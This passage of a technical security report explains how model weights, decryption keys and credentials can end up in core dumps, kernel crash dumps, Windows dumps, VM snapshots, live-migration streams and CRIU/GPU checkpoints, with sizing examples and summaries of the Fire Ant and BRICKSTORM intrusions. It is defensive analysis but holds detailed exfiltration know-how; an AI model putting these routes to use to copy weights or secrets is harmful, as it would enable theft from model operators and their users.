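| Weight file mapped privately, then changed | Yes, the whole mapping | The kernel treats it like private anonymous memory |
| Shared memory with a file name | No | The kernel counts it as a mapped file |
| Shared memory without a name, or whose file the program has deleted | Yes | The kernel counts it as anonymous |
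| Pinned staging buffer | Depends on how the program allocated it | Ordinary memory goes in; device mappings don't |
| Page cache | No | It belongs to the kernel, not to the process |
| GPU memory | No | It needs a separate GPU core dump or a GPU checkpoint |

The third row covers files that a program maps privately, so that any changes it makes stay in memory and never reach the file. According to code in a kernel change by the developer Jann Horn, once a program has written to such a mapping, the kernel dumps all of it, including the pages that still match the file. A server that maps its weights privately and then adjusts a few of them in place can therefore put the whole file into its dump. Large models are often split into several files with a mapping for each, in which case only the mappings that were written to are dumped in full.

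Whether a core dump includes staging buffers is harder to predict. Before copying weights to a GPU, a server often places them in pinned memory, which the operating system cannot move, so that the GPU can fetch them directly. If the program pins memory it has allocated in the usual way, the default filter includes it. If the GPU driver provides the memory through a device mapping, the kernel may class it as device I/O, which it never dumps. Programs tend to reuse a staging buffer for successive portions of the model, so a dump that includes the buffer would contain only the last portions copied.

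Suppose the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, with its 140 GB of weights, runs on four GPUs. Each GPU has its own server process, which handles 35 GB of the weights. Each process also has 2 GB of working data and a 1 GB staging buffer in ordinary memory, and one process crashes.

The dump is about 3 GB if the server mapped its weight files and left them unchanged, or if it read the weights into a private buffer and returned that memory to the system after copying them to the GPU. At most 1 GB of the dump is weights, less than 1% of the model.

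If the server kept the private buffer, the dump is 38 GB. By default, systemd-coredump saves at most 32 GiB (34.4 GB) on 64-bit machines, so the saved file is missing about 3.6 GB but still contains at least 31 GB of the 35 GB of weights. The kernel writes mappings in address order by default, and a program's main heap usually comes before its large buffers, so truncation is more likely to cut off weights than a key on the main heap.

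To collect most of the model this way, a thief would need dumps from all four processes, about 137 GB. By default, systemd limits stored dumps to 10% of the disk and deletes older ones to make room. All four would fit within that limit on a 2 TB disk but not on a 1 TB disk, unless they compressed well, which weights generally don't. These limits don't protect a small model. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each take 16 GB, which easily fits in one dump, unless the system keeps dumps in systemd's log, the journal, where the limit is 767 MB.

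A 3 GB dump with hardly any weights can still be enough to steal the model. If the server decrypts its weight files itself, the decryption key may be in the working data, and a thief who has the dump and a copy of the encrypted files can use the key to decrypt all 140 GB. The working data may also include users' recent prompts and the credentials the server uses to download its weights. Developers can exclude memory regions from dumps, but to keep the key out they have to know where every copy of it is.

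## Crash dumps of the operating system kernel

Writing a core dump requires a working kernel. When the kernel crashes, its disk drivers and file systems may be faulty too, so Linux starts a second kernel to copy the memory. This mechanism is called kdump, and the file it produces is called a vmcore. A vmcore can include the memory of every program on the machine, though the usual settings leave most of that out.

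### How kdump makes the copy

The Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for Kdump* describes the process, which begins long before any crash:

1. At boot, the kernel reserves a block of memory that it will not use itself. Red Hat's *Configuring kdump on the command line* gives the defaults for Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 10 as 256 MB on machines with 2 to 64 GB of memory and 512 MB on larger ones.
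2. A service loads a second kernel, the capture kernel, into the reserved block. The first kernel also stores a header there that describes the layout of its memory.
3. When the first kernel panics, the processor jumps directly to the capture kernel. The machine doesn't go through a normal restart, so the old memory stays as it was.
4. The capture kernel runs inside its reserved block and presents the old memory as a file, `/proc/vmcore`.
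5. A program called makedumpfile reads that file, skips unwanted pages, compresses the rest and writes the result, by default under `/var/crash`.
6. The machine reboots as usual.

The reservation also protects the capture kernel from network cards and other devices that write directly to memory, since these may keep doing so after the crash.

Anyone with root access can deliberately crash the kernel with a single command, and administrators can configure it to panic even on a warning.

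Many servers have kdump enabled by default. RHEL 8 installs and activates it, according to Red Hat's *Installing and configuring kdump*. Ubuntu has done the same since version 24.10 on machines that meet the conditions listed in its *Kernel crash dump*. These include having less than 2 TB of memory and free space in `/var` of more than five times the memory and swap space combined. A server with 512 GB of memory therefore needs over 2.5 TB free, and some AI servers will not qualify. NVIDIA's *Additional Features and Instructions* describes a script for DGX A100 servers that can set kdump to save either the kernel's log alone or the log and a vmcore. The log is often enough to diagnose a crash and contains far less of the machine's memory than a vmcore.

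### The five filter bits

The kernel keeps a small record of what each physical page is for. makedumpfile finds these records in the crashed kernel's memory and uses them to sort the pages into classes. The tool's manual, ManKier's *makedumpfile*, defines the five numbered filters:

- 1 leaves out pages filled with zeros.
- 2 leaves out page cache without the "private" flag.
- 4 leaves out all page cache, with or without that flag.
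- 8 leaves out the data of user programs.
- 16 leaves out free pages.

The "private" flag has nothing to do with confidentiality. It marks a page to which a file system has attached its own bookkeeping.

Each number sets one bit of the "dump level", the total that an administrator gives makedumpfile. Level 0 copies everything, and level 31 turns on all five filters.

Level 31 is the default on the main distributions. Red Hat's example configuration uses it, and AlmaLinux, a free system built to match Red Hat's, applies it even if the administrator has commented the setting out. Debian's *kdump-tools.conf(5)* and openSUSE's *KDUMP(5)* give the same default, and Ubuntu's crash logs show that it is used there too. Programs' memory is therefore saved only if an administrator lowers the level or the filter fails.

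### Page counts on two machines

makedumpfile can also count the pages in each class on a running machine, so that administrators can estimate the size of a dump. Red Hat publishes one such report in its RHEL 10 manual. The sizes below assume pages of 4,096 bytes. On IBM's POWER processors, where Red Hat uses 64 KB pages, the same counts would mean sixteen times as much memory.

The last column describes a hypothetical inference server with 512 GB of memory, running the 70-billion-parameter model from the core dump example. Its four processes have kept all 140 GB of weights in private buffers, along with 12 GB of other data. The kernel also has the whole weight file in its page cache, and that copy is plaintext too because the encryption is at the disk level.

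| Class of page | Filter | Red Hat's machine, pages | Red Hat's machine, size | Inference server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1 | 501,635 | 2.05 GB | 2 GB |
| Cache, not private | 2 | 51,657 | 212 MB | 149 GB |
| Cache, private | 4 | 5,442 | 22 MB | 1 GB |
| User data | 8 | 16,301 | 67 MB | 152 GB |
| Free | 16 | 77,738,211 | 318.4 GB | 198 GB |
| Kernel data | None | 1,333,192 | 5.46 GB | 10 GB |
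| Total | | 79,646,438 | 326.2 GB | 512 GB |

Red Hat's machine was almost idle, with nearly 98% of its memory free. A level 31 dump would be 5.46 GB before compression, or 1.7% of the machine's memory. A level 1 dump would be about 324 GB, nearly all of it free pages, which may still hold data from programs that have exited.

On a machine that has read a lot of files, though, page cache can take up most of the memory. In a report Oracle published from a machine with 14.8 GB of memory, page cache took up 92% and kernel data 541 MB. An inference server that has just loaded a model would have a large cache for the same reason.

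Here is what different levels would save from the inference server, again before compression:

| Level | Pages left out | Size of dump | Copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zeros | 510 GB | Two |
| 17 | Zeros, free | 312 GB | Two |
| 23 | Zeros, cache, free | 162 GB | One, from the programs' buffers |
| 25 | Zeros, user data, free | 160 GB | One, from the page cache |
| 31 | All five classes | 10 GB | None |

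The dump omits the weights only when the filters for both user data and cache are on. An administrator who excludes user data but keeps the cache, perhaps to investigate a file system fault, still saves the whole model. If the server had mapped its weight files instead of reading them into buffers, the only copy in main memory would be in the page cache, and level 23 would remove it. The filter for user data also removes huge pages, which programs sometimes use for large buffers, according to Red Hat's *Supported kdump filtering levels*.

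The "None" in the last row may not always hold, because makedumpfile keeps any page it can't place in one of the five classes. Memory that a GPU driver has allocated for a program may therefore count as kernel data. A staging buffer of that kind could leave about a gigabyte of weights in a level 31 dump, which is a fragment of this model but could be a large part of a small one.

### Why a small dump can still unlock the weights

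Level 31 works well against copying the model directly, but the 10 GB it leaves in the dump may include the key to the disk where the model is stored. The Linux kernel performs full-disk encryption, so it has to keep the disk's key in its own memory while the disk is in use, and makedumpfile doesn't filter that memory.

The documentation supports this indirectly. The Linux kernel documentation describes an option for writing dumps to an encrypted disk, in which the running kernel passes the disk's keys to the capture kernel through reserved memory, so it must have them. openSUSE warns that dumps "may contain sensitive information" and therefore checks a remote server's identity before sending one, even though its default dump level is 31. None of these documents reports finding a disk key in a filtered dump, so for now the argument rests on how disk encryption works. The argument doesn't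 apply to drives that encrypt data themselves and keep the key in the drive.

A thief would need both the dump and the encrypted data, which might come from a backup or a discarded drive. Changing the disk's passphrase after the crash would not help, because in Linux's standard disk encryption the passphrase only unlocks the key that encrypts the data, and that key stays the same until someone re-encrypts the disk.

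The location of network keys varies more. Encrypted tunnels such as IPsec and WireGuard normally run in the kernel, so their keys are in kernel memory. Web servers usually handle encryption themselves, so their private keys are in user memory, which level 31 removes. Level 31 also removes the key that an inference server uses to decrypt its weight files, except for any copy left in a kernel buffer. A default core dump and a default kernel crash dump therefore expose almost entirely different secrets, and an organisation that protects only one may still lose its weights through the other.

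makedumpfile can also erase particular pieces of kernel data (redaction). The administrator lists the kernel variables and fields to remove, and the tool overwrites them with the letter X. Besides knowing where every copy of a key is, the administrator needs the kernel's full debugging file, which ManKier notes is too large for the small starter file system from which the capture kernel often runs. In practice an administrator might have to save the dump first and redact it after the reboot, so the original would have been on disk for a while with the keys in it.

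### When the filter fails

To sort pages, makedumpfile has to understand the crashed kernel's internal layout. Kernel developers change that layout, and the tool is sometimes not updated in time. If makedumpfile fails on Debian or Ubuntu, the script that runs it copies the whole of `/proc/vmcore` with the ordinary file-copying command `cp`. Debian's *kdump-config(8)* manual page, hosted on linuxmanpag.es, lists this fallback among the tool's normal messages.

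Launchpad's *makedumpfile falls back to cp*, a bug report on Ubuntu's tracker, describes how this happened on Ubuntu 20.04. Linux 5.12 added a flag to the kernel's records of memory, after which makedumpfile could fail to translate addresses and stop. The script then used cp to save all of memory. An engineer later ran a corrected version of makedumpfile on one of the resulting files, which shrank from 2 TB to 4.5 GB. The original file contained all user data, although the machine had a setting that should have excluded it.

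A typing mistake can have the same effect. While testing the correction, another engineer set the level to 32, which doesn't exist. On an older Ubuntu release, makedumpfile rejected the number and the script again fell back to a full copy. One of Ubuntu's kernel developers said in the discussion that it was "not unusual" for a release to include a makedumpfile that couldn't handle that release's kernel.

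Trial crashes may not reveal the problem. In *makedumpfile fail to strip pages*, Friedrich (2024), an engineer at the hosting company Hetzner, described servers set to level 31 whose dumps were the right size whenever he crashed them on purpose. When they crashed for other reasons, the dumps were as large as the machine's memory and failed to reach the remote collection server. He didn't know why, and it's unclear from his message whether the fallback to `cp` was the cause.

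The fallback makes sense for debugging, because an oversized dump is more useful than none, but losing the dump would be safer for secrecy. Red Hat's default does the opposite of the fallback. If saving the dump fails, the machine reboots and the dump is lost. A shortage of disk space may also prevent a full copy, but that offers little protection on a server built to store large models.

By default, openSUSE and Debian do not delete old kernel dumps, whereas systemd deletes old core dumps. An unfiltered vmcore can therefore remain in `/var/crash` for years.

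### Windows dump types

Windows doesn't start a second kernel. The crashing system writes the dump to space it has already set aside in the page file, which Windows otherwise uses as an overflow for memory, and copies it to `Memory.dmp` after the restart. Microsoft's documentation distinguishes several types:

| Type | Kernel memory | User programs' memory | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Only the error code, driver list and details of the thread that crashed | Practically none | At most a few hundred kilobytes in all |
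| Kernel | Yes | No | Leaves out unallocated memory |
| Complete | Yes | Yes | All the physical memory that Windows uses |
| Active | Yes | Yes | Leaves out free pages, the file cache and the memory of guest virtual machines |
| Live | Yes | Optional | Windows makes it without crashing |

The usual default, an "automatic" dump, has the same contents as a kernel dump and differs only in how Windows manages the page file.

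A kernel dump is roughly equivalent to level 31 on Linux and carries the same risk of exposing disk-encryption keys. A complete dump is close to level 0. Microsoft designed the active dump to be much smaller than a complete dump by leaving out pages that rarely help with debugging. But it resembles level 23, so on a machine like the inference server it would still save the 140 GB of weights in the programs' buffers. On a virtual machine host, it would omit the guests' memory, which a complete dump would include.

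The Board's footnote implied that the supposed Storm-0558 dump was of a whole Windows machine. If so, it would have to be a complete dump, an active dump, or a live dump that included user memory to contain a key from an ordinary program.

Live dumps are the easiest to overlook, because the machine keeps running and no outage prompts anyone to look for a new file. On recent versions of Windows 11, an administrator can request one from Task Manager, and Windows can create one itself when a component stops responding.

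### GPU memory that the kernel manages

A vmcore leaves out the memory of a normal graphics card at every level, because the kernel doesn't treat it as main memory. In NVIDIA's Grace Hopper and its successors, however, the processor and GPU can use each other's memory directly, and in one mode the GPU's memory appears to Linux as an additional bank of ordinary memory.

NVIDIA calls this NUMA mode. *Understanding GB200 Performance Impact of Memory Spillover in NUMA Mode* (Pathak, 2025), written for the cloud company Crusoe, describes it as the default driver setting on GB200 systems. In this mode, programs can allocate GPU memory through standard Linux functions, and the kernel can move data there by itself. In a post in *GH200* on the NVIDIA Developer Forums, one user suspected that page cache was filling the GPU's memory.

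In the alternative mode, NVIDIA's driver manages the GPU memory and reports its size to the operating system as zero, according to NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)*. NVIDIA's *Understanding Memory Management on Hardware-Coherent Platforms* reports that this mode is now the default for some deployments that use Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. It is also the default on the DGX Station GB300 from driver version R610, and NVIDIA's *Mixed Coherency Environment* advises against NUMA mode there.

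No published source appears to establish whether a kernel dump in NUMA mode includes the GPU's memory. The closest is Red Hat's *How should the crashkernel parameter be configured for using kdump on HPE*, which describes a Grace Hopper server that could not produce a vmcore until its administrators reserved 2 GB for the capture kernel. So kdump can work on such a machine, but the article doesn't cover which memory the vmcore contained.

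A level 1 dump could contain the weights on the GPU, but probably only if the header that the kernel prepares before a crash lists the GPU's memory and the capture kernel can still read that memory after the GPU's driver has stopped. Level 31 should remove any weights that a program placed there through the ordinary Linux functions. It might not remove weights in memory that NVIDIA's driver had allocated if makedumpfile treated those pages as kernel data. In that case, the default filter would leave the main copy of the model in the dump.

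In the driver-managed mode, GPU memory is not visible to the kernel, so an ordinary vmcore should leave it out. An operator who uses NUMA mode could check whether the vmcore includes GPU memory by filling that memory with a recognisable pattern, crashing a test machine and searching the vmcore for the pattern.

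## Virtual machine snapshots and live migration

A memory snapshot of a virtual machine contains almost all of the guest's memory, including the memory of ordinary programs, which a kernel crash dump leaves out by default. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, has to save nearly every page so that the guest can resume exactly where it stopped. It also handles guest memory as numbered pages, with no reliable way to tell a cached file from a password.

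### How a hypervisor saves a running machine

Saving a running machine takes four steps:

1. The hypervisor pauses the virtual processors, or leaves them running and tracks which pages they change.
2. It copies the guest's memory to storage.
3. It records the contents of the processor registers and the state of virtual devices such as the network card. If the guest is still running, the hypervisor pauses it for this.
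4. It finishes writing the files and lets the guest continue, or leaves it stopped if the operator asked to suspend it.

Pausing the machine is simpler, but writing 512 GB to storage at 2 GB per second takes more than four minutes. Even short pauses cause trouble. Databases and banking applications can crash when a VMware host pauses them to write their memory to disk, according to Broadcom's *Sensitive Virtual Machines become impacted by snapshot with memory/snapshot consolidation stun time*. Broadcom, which owns VMware, advises operators to leave memory out of snapshots of these machines. "Sensitive" in the title means sensitive to pauses, but leaving out memory also keeps the secrets it holds out of the snapshot files.

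Whether a snapshot includes memory depends on the product and its settings. VMware describes memory snapshots as the default selection for its vSphere server software. Microsoft's Hyper-V calls snapshots checkpoints. Its default "production" checkpoints save only the disk, while "standard" checkpoints also save memory. In an exercise in Microsoft's *Using checkpoints to revert virtual machines to a previous state*, the reader types a sentence into Notepad without saving it, makes a standard checkpoint, closes Notepad and restores the checkpoint. Notepad is open again with the unsaved sentence in it. A decrypted key that had existed only in memory would come back in the same way.

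The files have different names on each platform:

| Hypervisor | File | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| VMware | `.vmem` | The guest's main memory |
| VMware | `.vmsn` | The state of the machine at the snapshot, sometimes including its memory |
| VMware | `.vmss` | The state of a suspended machine, sometimes including its memory |
| VMware | `.vswp` | Guest memory that the host has moved to disk to free its own |
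| VMware | `.vmdk` | A virtual disk |
| Hyper-V | `.vmrs` | Saved memory and device state |
| Hyper-V | `.avhdx` | Changes to a virtual disk since the checkpoint |
| QEMU | `.qcow2` | A virtual disk and, after the `savevm` command, the memory as well |
| QEMU | A file that the operator names | Memory and device state |

The name of a `.vmsn` file doesn't show whether it contains the guest's memory. VMware creates one for every snapshot, with or without memory, and the version without memory is much smaller. According to Broadcom's *VMEM File Not Generated After Taking memory Snapshot*, machines with virtual hardware version 10 or lower have no separate `.vmem` file even for a memory snapshot. The `.vmsn` file then holds the memory. *VMware Snapshot File*, from the documentation for the memory-analysis program Volatility, lists processor registers and small screenshots of the guest among the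 other contents of such files.

In QEMU, the open-source program behind much Linux virtualisation, `savevm` stores the virtual machine's memory inside the disk image. An administrator who copies a `.qcow2` file to back up the disk may unknowingly copy the memory too.

Scheduled backups usually don't include memory. VMware recommends "quiesced" snapshots for them, in which software inside the guest first brings the file system into a consistent state. An operator can't combine this option with a memory snapshot. However, memory can still end up in a backup archive when nobody asked for a memory snapshot. According to Microsoft, Hyper-V's default checkpoint falls back to a standard one, which includes memory, if it can't make a production checkpoint. In a support article, Microsoft also advises backup programs to include the `.vmrs` file, since leaving it out loses data that was in memory.

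### Why encrypting the guest's disk does not help

If a guest encrypts its own disk with BitLocker on Windows or the equivalent on Linux, its kernel keeps the disk's key in memory while the guest is running. The hypervisor copies the memory page holding that key like any other. A virtual security chip doesn't prevent this, because it only controls whether the guest receives the key at startup.

VMware by default stores a snapshot's files alongside the machine's virtual disk, so an attacker who gets at the snapshot can obtain the encrypted disk more easily than one who has a kernel crash dump. Publicly available tools can find BitLocker's key in the memory files of several hypervisors and use it to decrypt the disk.

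If the inference server from the kernel dump example ran as a virtual machine, a snapshot would contain both copies of its weights and the free pages. Snapshots have no dump level that could exclude any of this.

*vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* (Carrera, 2026), a guide from Google's security subsidiary Mandiant, lists which measures stop which thefts. BitLocker protects the virtual disk if someone attaches it to another machine. For memory snapshots, the guide recommends VMware's own virtual machine encryption, which works outside the guest.

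### Intrusions that used snapshots and clones

Attackers have taken credentials from memory snapshots. The Hacker News (2025) described an espionage campaign that the security company Sygnia investigated and named Fire Ant. The attackers exploited a flaw in vCenter, the server that manages a company's VMware hosts, and then took the credentials of a service account, `vpxuser`, that gave them access to the hosts. The credentials they extracted from memory snapshots included those of domain controllers, the servers that check passwords for a Windows network.

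Hack The Box, a security training company, describes how the attackers ran a compiled copy of Volatility, renamed UpdateApp, on the `.vmem` files of suspended or snapshotted machines. They extracted password hashes and other stored credentials, then deleted the snapshots. Security software in a Windows guest commonly watches for programs that read the login process's memory, but it had nothing to detect here because the attackers searched the copy outside the guest.

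A second series of intrusions involved copies of disks. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, reported that in at least two cases suspected Chinese hackers had used vCenter to clone important Windows servers, including domain controllers and password vaults. An attacker can open such a clone's file system and copy files such as the database of a domain's password hashes. The attackers never switched the clones on, so the security software installed on them never ran. In the log published by Yoder and colleagues, the attackers began cloning a domain controller at 03:37, had the copy within five minutes and deleted it at 04:05.

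Disk encryption inside the guest would have hindered anyone opening these clones, but not the Fire Ant attackers. A disk clone is enough to steal a domain controller's password hashes, which are stored on disk, but a thief who wants a signing key or model weights that exist in plaintext only while a program is using them must get them from memory.

CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the US National Security Agency and Canada's cyber security centre, warns that BRICKSTORM's operators can steal "cloned virtual machine (VM) snapshots" to extract credentials. It doesn't specify whether these snapshots include memory. In the intrusion it describes in detail, the attackers copied password databases from running domain controllers and exported cryptographic keys from a server that issues login tokens, without needing a snapshot. Fire Ant is therefore much better evidence than the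 BRICKSTORM cases that attackers steal secrets from memory snapshots.

vCenter logs snapshot and clone operations, so deleting a snapshot or clone does not necessarily hide that it existed. But the BRICKSTORM attackers went unnoticed for 393 days on average, and Yoder and colleagues found that this was often longer than victims kept their logs. Microsoft also no longer had the logs it needed when it investigated the Storm-0558 key.

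### Hibernation and cloud suspend

When a computer hibernates, its operating system writes the machine's memory to disk, much as a hypervisor does for a guest. It then turns off the power and reads the memory back at the next start. Windows uses a file called `hiberfil.sys`, and Linux normally uses its swap space. The system can leave out pages that it can reload from ordinary files, so the image is often smaller than the machine's memory.

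Disk encryption helps protect the memory of a guest that hibernates, because the hibernation file is on the guest's own disk and the disk's key disappears from memory when the power goes off. On Linux, this holds only if the administrator has also encrypted the swap space. Suspending the same machine from the hypervisor has nearly the same effect for the user, but the hypervisor writes the guest's memory, including the key, outside the guest's encrypted disk.

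A disk-only snapshot of a hibernated machine also contains a memory image, because the snapshot includes the hibernation file.

On Amazon's EC2, hibernation writes a virtual machine's memory to its root disk, which Amazon requires customers to encrypt because the memory may contain sensitive data. Amazon's storage service encrypts the disk outside the guest, so anyone whose cloud account has permission to use both the disk and its key can still read the memory image. Google's Compute Engine saves a suspended machine's memory in Google's own storage for up to 60 days.

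### How live migration copies memory

Live migration moves a running machine to another host, for instance so that an administrator can repair the first one. QEMU migrates a machine with largely the same code it uses to save one to disk, according to its *Migration framework*, so the migration stream carries the same contents as a memory snapshot. Live migration is difficult because the guest keeps changing its memory while the hypervisor is sending it.

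Live migration usually uses a method called pre-copy. The hypervisor sends all of the guest's memory to the new host while the guest runs, then repeatedly sends the pages that changed during the previous round. When few enough changed pages remain, it pauses the guest, sends those pages with the processor and device state, and starts the machine on the new host.

Suppose a guest with memory of size M changes that memory at a steady rate D, and the network sends data at speed B. The first round, round 0, sends all the memory and takes M/B seconds. During that time the guest changes D × M/B of its memory, which round 1 has to send. Each round sends D/B times as much as the one before, so round i sends M(D/B)^i. If D is less than B, the total data sent approaches M/(1 − D/B) as the number of rounds grows.

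For a machine with 512 GB of memory, a network that carries 10 GB per second and a guest that changes 2 GB per second, the total approaches 512/(1 − 0.2) = 640 GB. Suppose the hypervisor may pause the guest for at most 0.3 seconds, which is QEMU's default. The rounds are then:

| Round | Data sent | Time | Changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 GB | 51.2 s | 102.4 GB |
| 1 | 102.4 GB | 10.2 s | 20.5 GB |
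| 2 | 20.5 GB | 2.0 s | 4.1 GB |
| 3 | 4.1 GB | 0.4 s | 0.8 GB |
| Last, with the guest paused | 0.8 GB | 0.08 s | Nothing |

The move takes about 64 seconds, and users notice a pause of less than a tenth of a second. If the guest changed 9 GB per second instead, the total data sent would approach 5,120 GB. At 10 GB per second or more, the copying rounds would never shrink, and the hypervisor would have to slow the guest down or switch to post-copy, which starts the machine on the new host and then fetches the missing pages.

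Programs often change the same pages repeatedly, and a page that changes a hundred times in one round has to be sent only once in the next. D should therefore count distinct pages, which usually makes the total smaller than an estimate based on the program's raw write speed.

Model weights don't change while a server is answering requests, so they cross the network once, in round 0. A 140 GB copy takes 14 seconds at this speed. An eavesdropper may get more keys and passwords from a migration than from a snapshot, because a snapshot records memory at one moment, while the stream in this example includes 128 GB of newer versions of pages already sent. If a program wipes a password half a minute into the migration, the host may already have sent the page that contained it.

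### Which platforms encrypt the stream

| Platform | By default | To make encryption certain |
|---|---|---|
| VMware vSphere, 6.5 and later | Encrypted if both hosts support it | Set the machine's option to "Required", or encrypt the machine itself |
| Hyper-V | Not encrypted | Turn on encryption of saved state and migration traffic, or use a shielded machine |
| QEMU with libvirt | Not encrypted | Request TLS for each migration, or force it in the host's configuration |
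| OpenStack with QEMU | Not encrypted | Set up QEMU's own TLS on the hosts and turn it on in OpenStack |
| OKD | Encrypted with TLS | Keep the default |

TLS is a protocol that also protects web traffic. OKD is the community version of Red Hat's OpenShift, which can run virtual machines alongside containers. *About live migration* gives OKD's default for live migration.

VMware's live migration, vMotion, sent memory in clear text up to version 6.0, according to Tenable's *VMCH-80-000203 Virtual machines (VMs) must enable encryption for vMotion*, a check based on DISA's security guide for vSphere 8. The default setting, "Opportunistic", still permits clear text if one of the hosts is that old. Carrera recommends "Required" for important machines, because a domain controller's memory includes the hash of `krbtgt`, an account whose key protects every login ticket in the domain. The default already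 encrypts migrations between two current hosts, so the change matters mainly to companies that still run very old ones. Choosing "Required" also rules out the third setting, "Disabled". Broadcom's *OVF Template Deployment Resets 'Encrypted vMotion' and 'Encrypted FT' to Opportunistic* explains that machines deployed from an OVF template return to the default, so administrators may have to set "Required" again.

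Microsoft's *Set up hosts for live migration without Failover Clustering*, which covers Windows Server 2025, advises putting migration traffic on a trusted, private network because Hyper-V doesn't encrypt it. Microsoft also documents an option that encrypts both the saved state on disk and the migration traffic, but an administrator has to turn it on. According to Microsoft, Hyper-V enforces this encryption only for shielded virtual machines, which are designed to keep out the host's own administrators.

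QEMU originally used clear text for migration partly for speed. OpenStack's *Use VIR_MIGRATE_TLS to get QEMU's native TLS support for migration and NBD* quotes the developer Daniel Berrangé, who described the default as a clear-text connection between the two QEMU programs. Administrators could send migration traffic through an encrypted tunnel provided by libvirt, the software that commonly manages QEMU, but this slowed migration considerably and could not carry the contents of disks. QEMU's developers later built TLS into QEMU itself. According to libvirt's *Guest migration*, an administrator can now make TLS compulsory with one line in a configuration file.

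An attacker who intercepts a live migration can alter the virtual machine's memory as well as read it. In *Empirical Exploitation of Live Virtual Machine Migration* (2008), Jon Oberheide, Evan Cooke and Farnam Jahanian of the University of Michigan demonstrated this with Xensploit, a tool that sat between the two hosts. On the Xen hypervisor, they changed the code of the guest's SSH server so that it let the attacker log in. They also pointed out that an attacker able to forge the commands that start a migration could have a machine sent to their own host. The products they tested are long obsolete, but an unencrypted, unauthenticated stream is still open to the same attack.

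Encrypting the migration stream protects the memory only in transit. The destination host decrypts it, and that host's administrators can then take a snapshot of it. Confidential virtual machines are meant to prevent this, but they need a different migration procedure.

### One image, many machines

Some services restore the same memory snapshot many times to save startup time. Starting a program from nothing can take seconds, mostly to load code and prepare data. An operator can do this once, save the machine and start every later copy from the saved image. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source hypervisor for small virtual machines, saves a snapshot as a memory file and a state file, and can start any number of machines from them.

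AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running customers' code on demand, has a feature called SnapStart that starts functions from snapshots. When a customer publishes a new version of a function, Lambda runs its startup code, saves an encrypted image of the machine's memory and disk, and starts later copies from that image. If the startup code fetched a database password, the password is in the image and in every machine started from it, so a flaw that exposes the memory of any one of those machines exposes the password.

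Replacing the password is also harder, because the image keeps the old one. New machines start with it until they fetch the replacement or the customer publishes a new version. Amazon's guidance for SnapStart is to refresh temporary credentials when the function handles a request, rather than rely on those loaded at startup. This is mainly because credentials may have expired by the time a machine starts, but it also limits how long a leaked image is useful. To keep a secret out of the image altogether, a customer has to fetch it only after the restore.

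Two virtual machines restored from the same snapshot could generate the same "random" key, because their random number generators start in the same state. Firecracker's documentation describes restoring a snapshot more than once as insecure unless the operator ensures that such values become unique again. Firecracker can notify the guest that it has been restored, and recent Linux kernels then reseed their random number generator. Programs with their own generators may have to reseed them separately. Amazon tells SnapStart customers to create unique identifiers and secrets after startup.

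Sandboxes for AI agents, the isolated machines in which an AI model runs code it has written, use the same technique. E2B, a company that rents out such sandboxes, builds them on Firecracker and lets customers pause one, saving its memory, and resume it later. The risk is greater than for an ordinary Lambda function because the operator often has no reason to trust the code in the sandbox. If the operator loaded an access key for a paid service before making the shared image, code that gains administrator rights in any of the sandboxes can search the memory for that key, even if the program that used it has exited. It is safer to make the image without credentials and to give each sandbox, after it starts, only those its task requires, although the saved memory of a paused sandbox will still contain them.

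### Machines with attached GPUs

Whether a snapshot can include weights in GPU memory depends on how the virtual machine uses the GPU. For large models, operators commonly assign whole GPUs directly to one virtual machine (passthrough). The hypervisor then can't save the GPU's state without support from the GPU's driver, which it usually lacks. VMware's documentation for vSphere 7 rules out snapshots of virtual machines with passthrough devices. That version reached end of life in October 2025, so this is weak evidence about current releases.

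QEMU's *Migration* lists migration of directly assigned devices as a feature on Linux, but it works only if the device's driver on the host can save and restore the device's state. Linux's general-purpose passthrough driver can't, so QEMU normally refuses to migrate a virtual machine with a whole GPU attached. An administrator can detach the GPU first, but this means stopping the programs that use it and losing the weights in its memory.

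NVIDIA's virtual GPU software divides a GPU among several virtual machines, and its driver can save each machine's share of the GPU's state. On hypervisors that support this, including VMware's, an administrator can suspend or migrate a virtual machine, and the saved state includes its GPU memory. The amount of data is an obstacle. If the driver can copy GPU memory only while the guest is paused, copying 80 GB at 10 GB per second pauses the guest for 8 seconds, which is a long interruption for a service that answers requests.

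A virtual machine that can't be snapshotted can still have its main memory copied to a file. The manual for `virsh`, libvirt's command-line tool, describes a memory-only dump as particularly useful for machines that use the host's devices directly. The dump saves main memory and processor registers for debugging, and it can't be used to resume the machine. On the inference server, the file would contain the two copies of the weights in main memory but not those on the GPUs.

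## Process checkpoints, GPU checkpoints and GPU core dumps

A process checkpoint is a saved copy of a running program, or a group of related ones, made so that an operator can restart from it later. The usual tool on Linux is the open-source CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace). With a plugin, CRIU can also save GPU memory, which ordinary core dumps leave out and virtual machine snapshots often can't capture. A GPU checkpoint of an inference server therefore normally contains the model's weights.

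### How CRIU saves a process

1. CRIU stops every thread of the program through ptrace, the kernel interface that debuggers use.
2. It reads the kernel's records of the program's memory regions, open files and network connections.
3. It injects a small piece of its own code into the program, which passes the contents of memory out from the inside.
4. It writes everything to a directory of image files, then ends the program or, if the operator has asked for this, lets it continue.

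CRIU also saves any processes the program has started. If one parent process launched the four processes of the inference server in the earlier examples, a single checkpoint covers them all, but a core dump covers only the process that crashed.

Like a core dump, a checkpoint leaves out the unchanged pages of mapped files, because CRIU can map the same file again later. CRIU has to save everything else the program needs to continue, including memory that a developer has excluded from core dumps. A key protected this way would still be in the checkpoint.

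### How GPU memory gets into the checkpoint

A GPU's memory and its queues of unfinished work lie outside the address space that CRIU can read, so it relies on plugins for each vendor's hardware, according to CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing*. Version 4.0, which CRIU (2024) released that September, introduced the plugin for NVIDIA. The plugin uses `cuda-checkpoint`, a small utility that operates a feature of NVIDIA's driver. (CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs.) NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* describes what the driver does:

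1. It blocks any new call that would affect the GPU.
2. It waits for the GPU to finish the work it already has.
3. It copies the GPU's memory into the program's main memory.
4. It releases the GPU, after which the program no longer refers to any GPU hardware.

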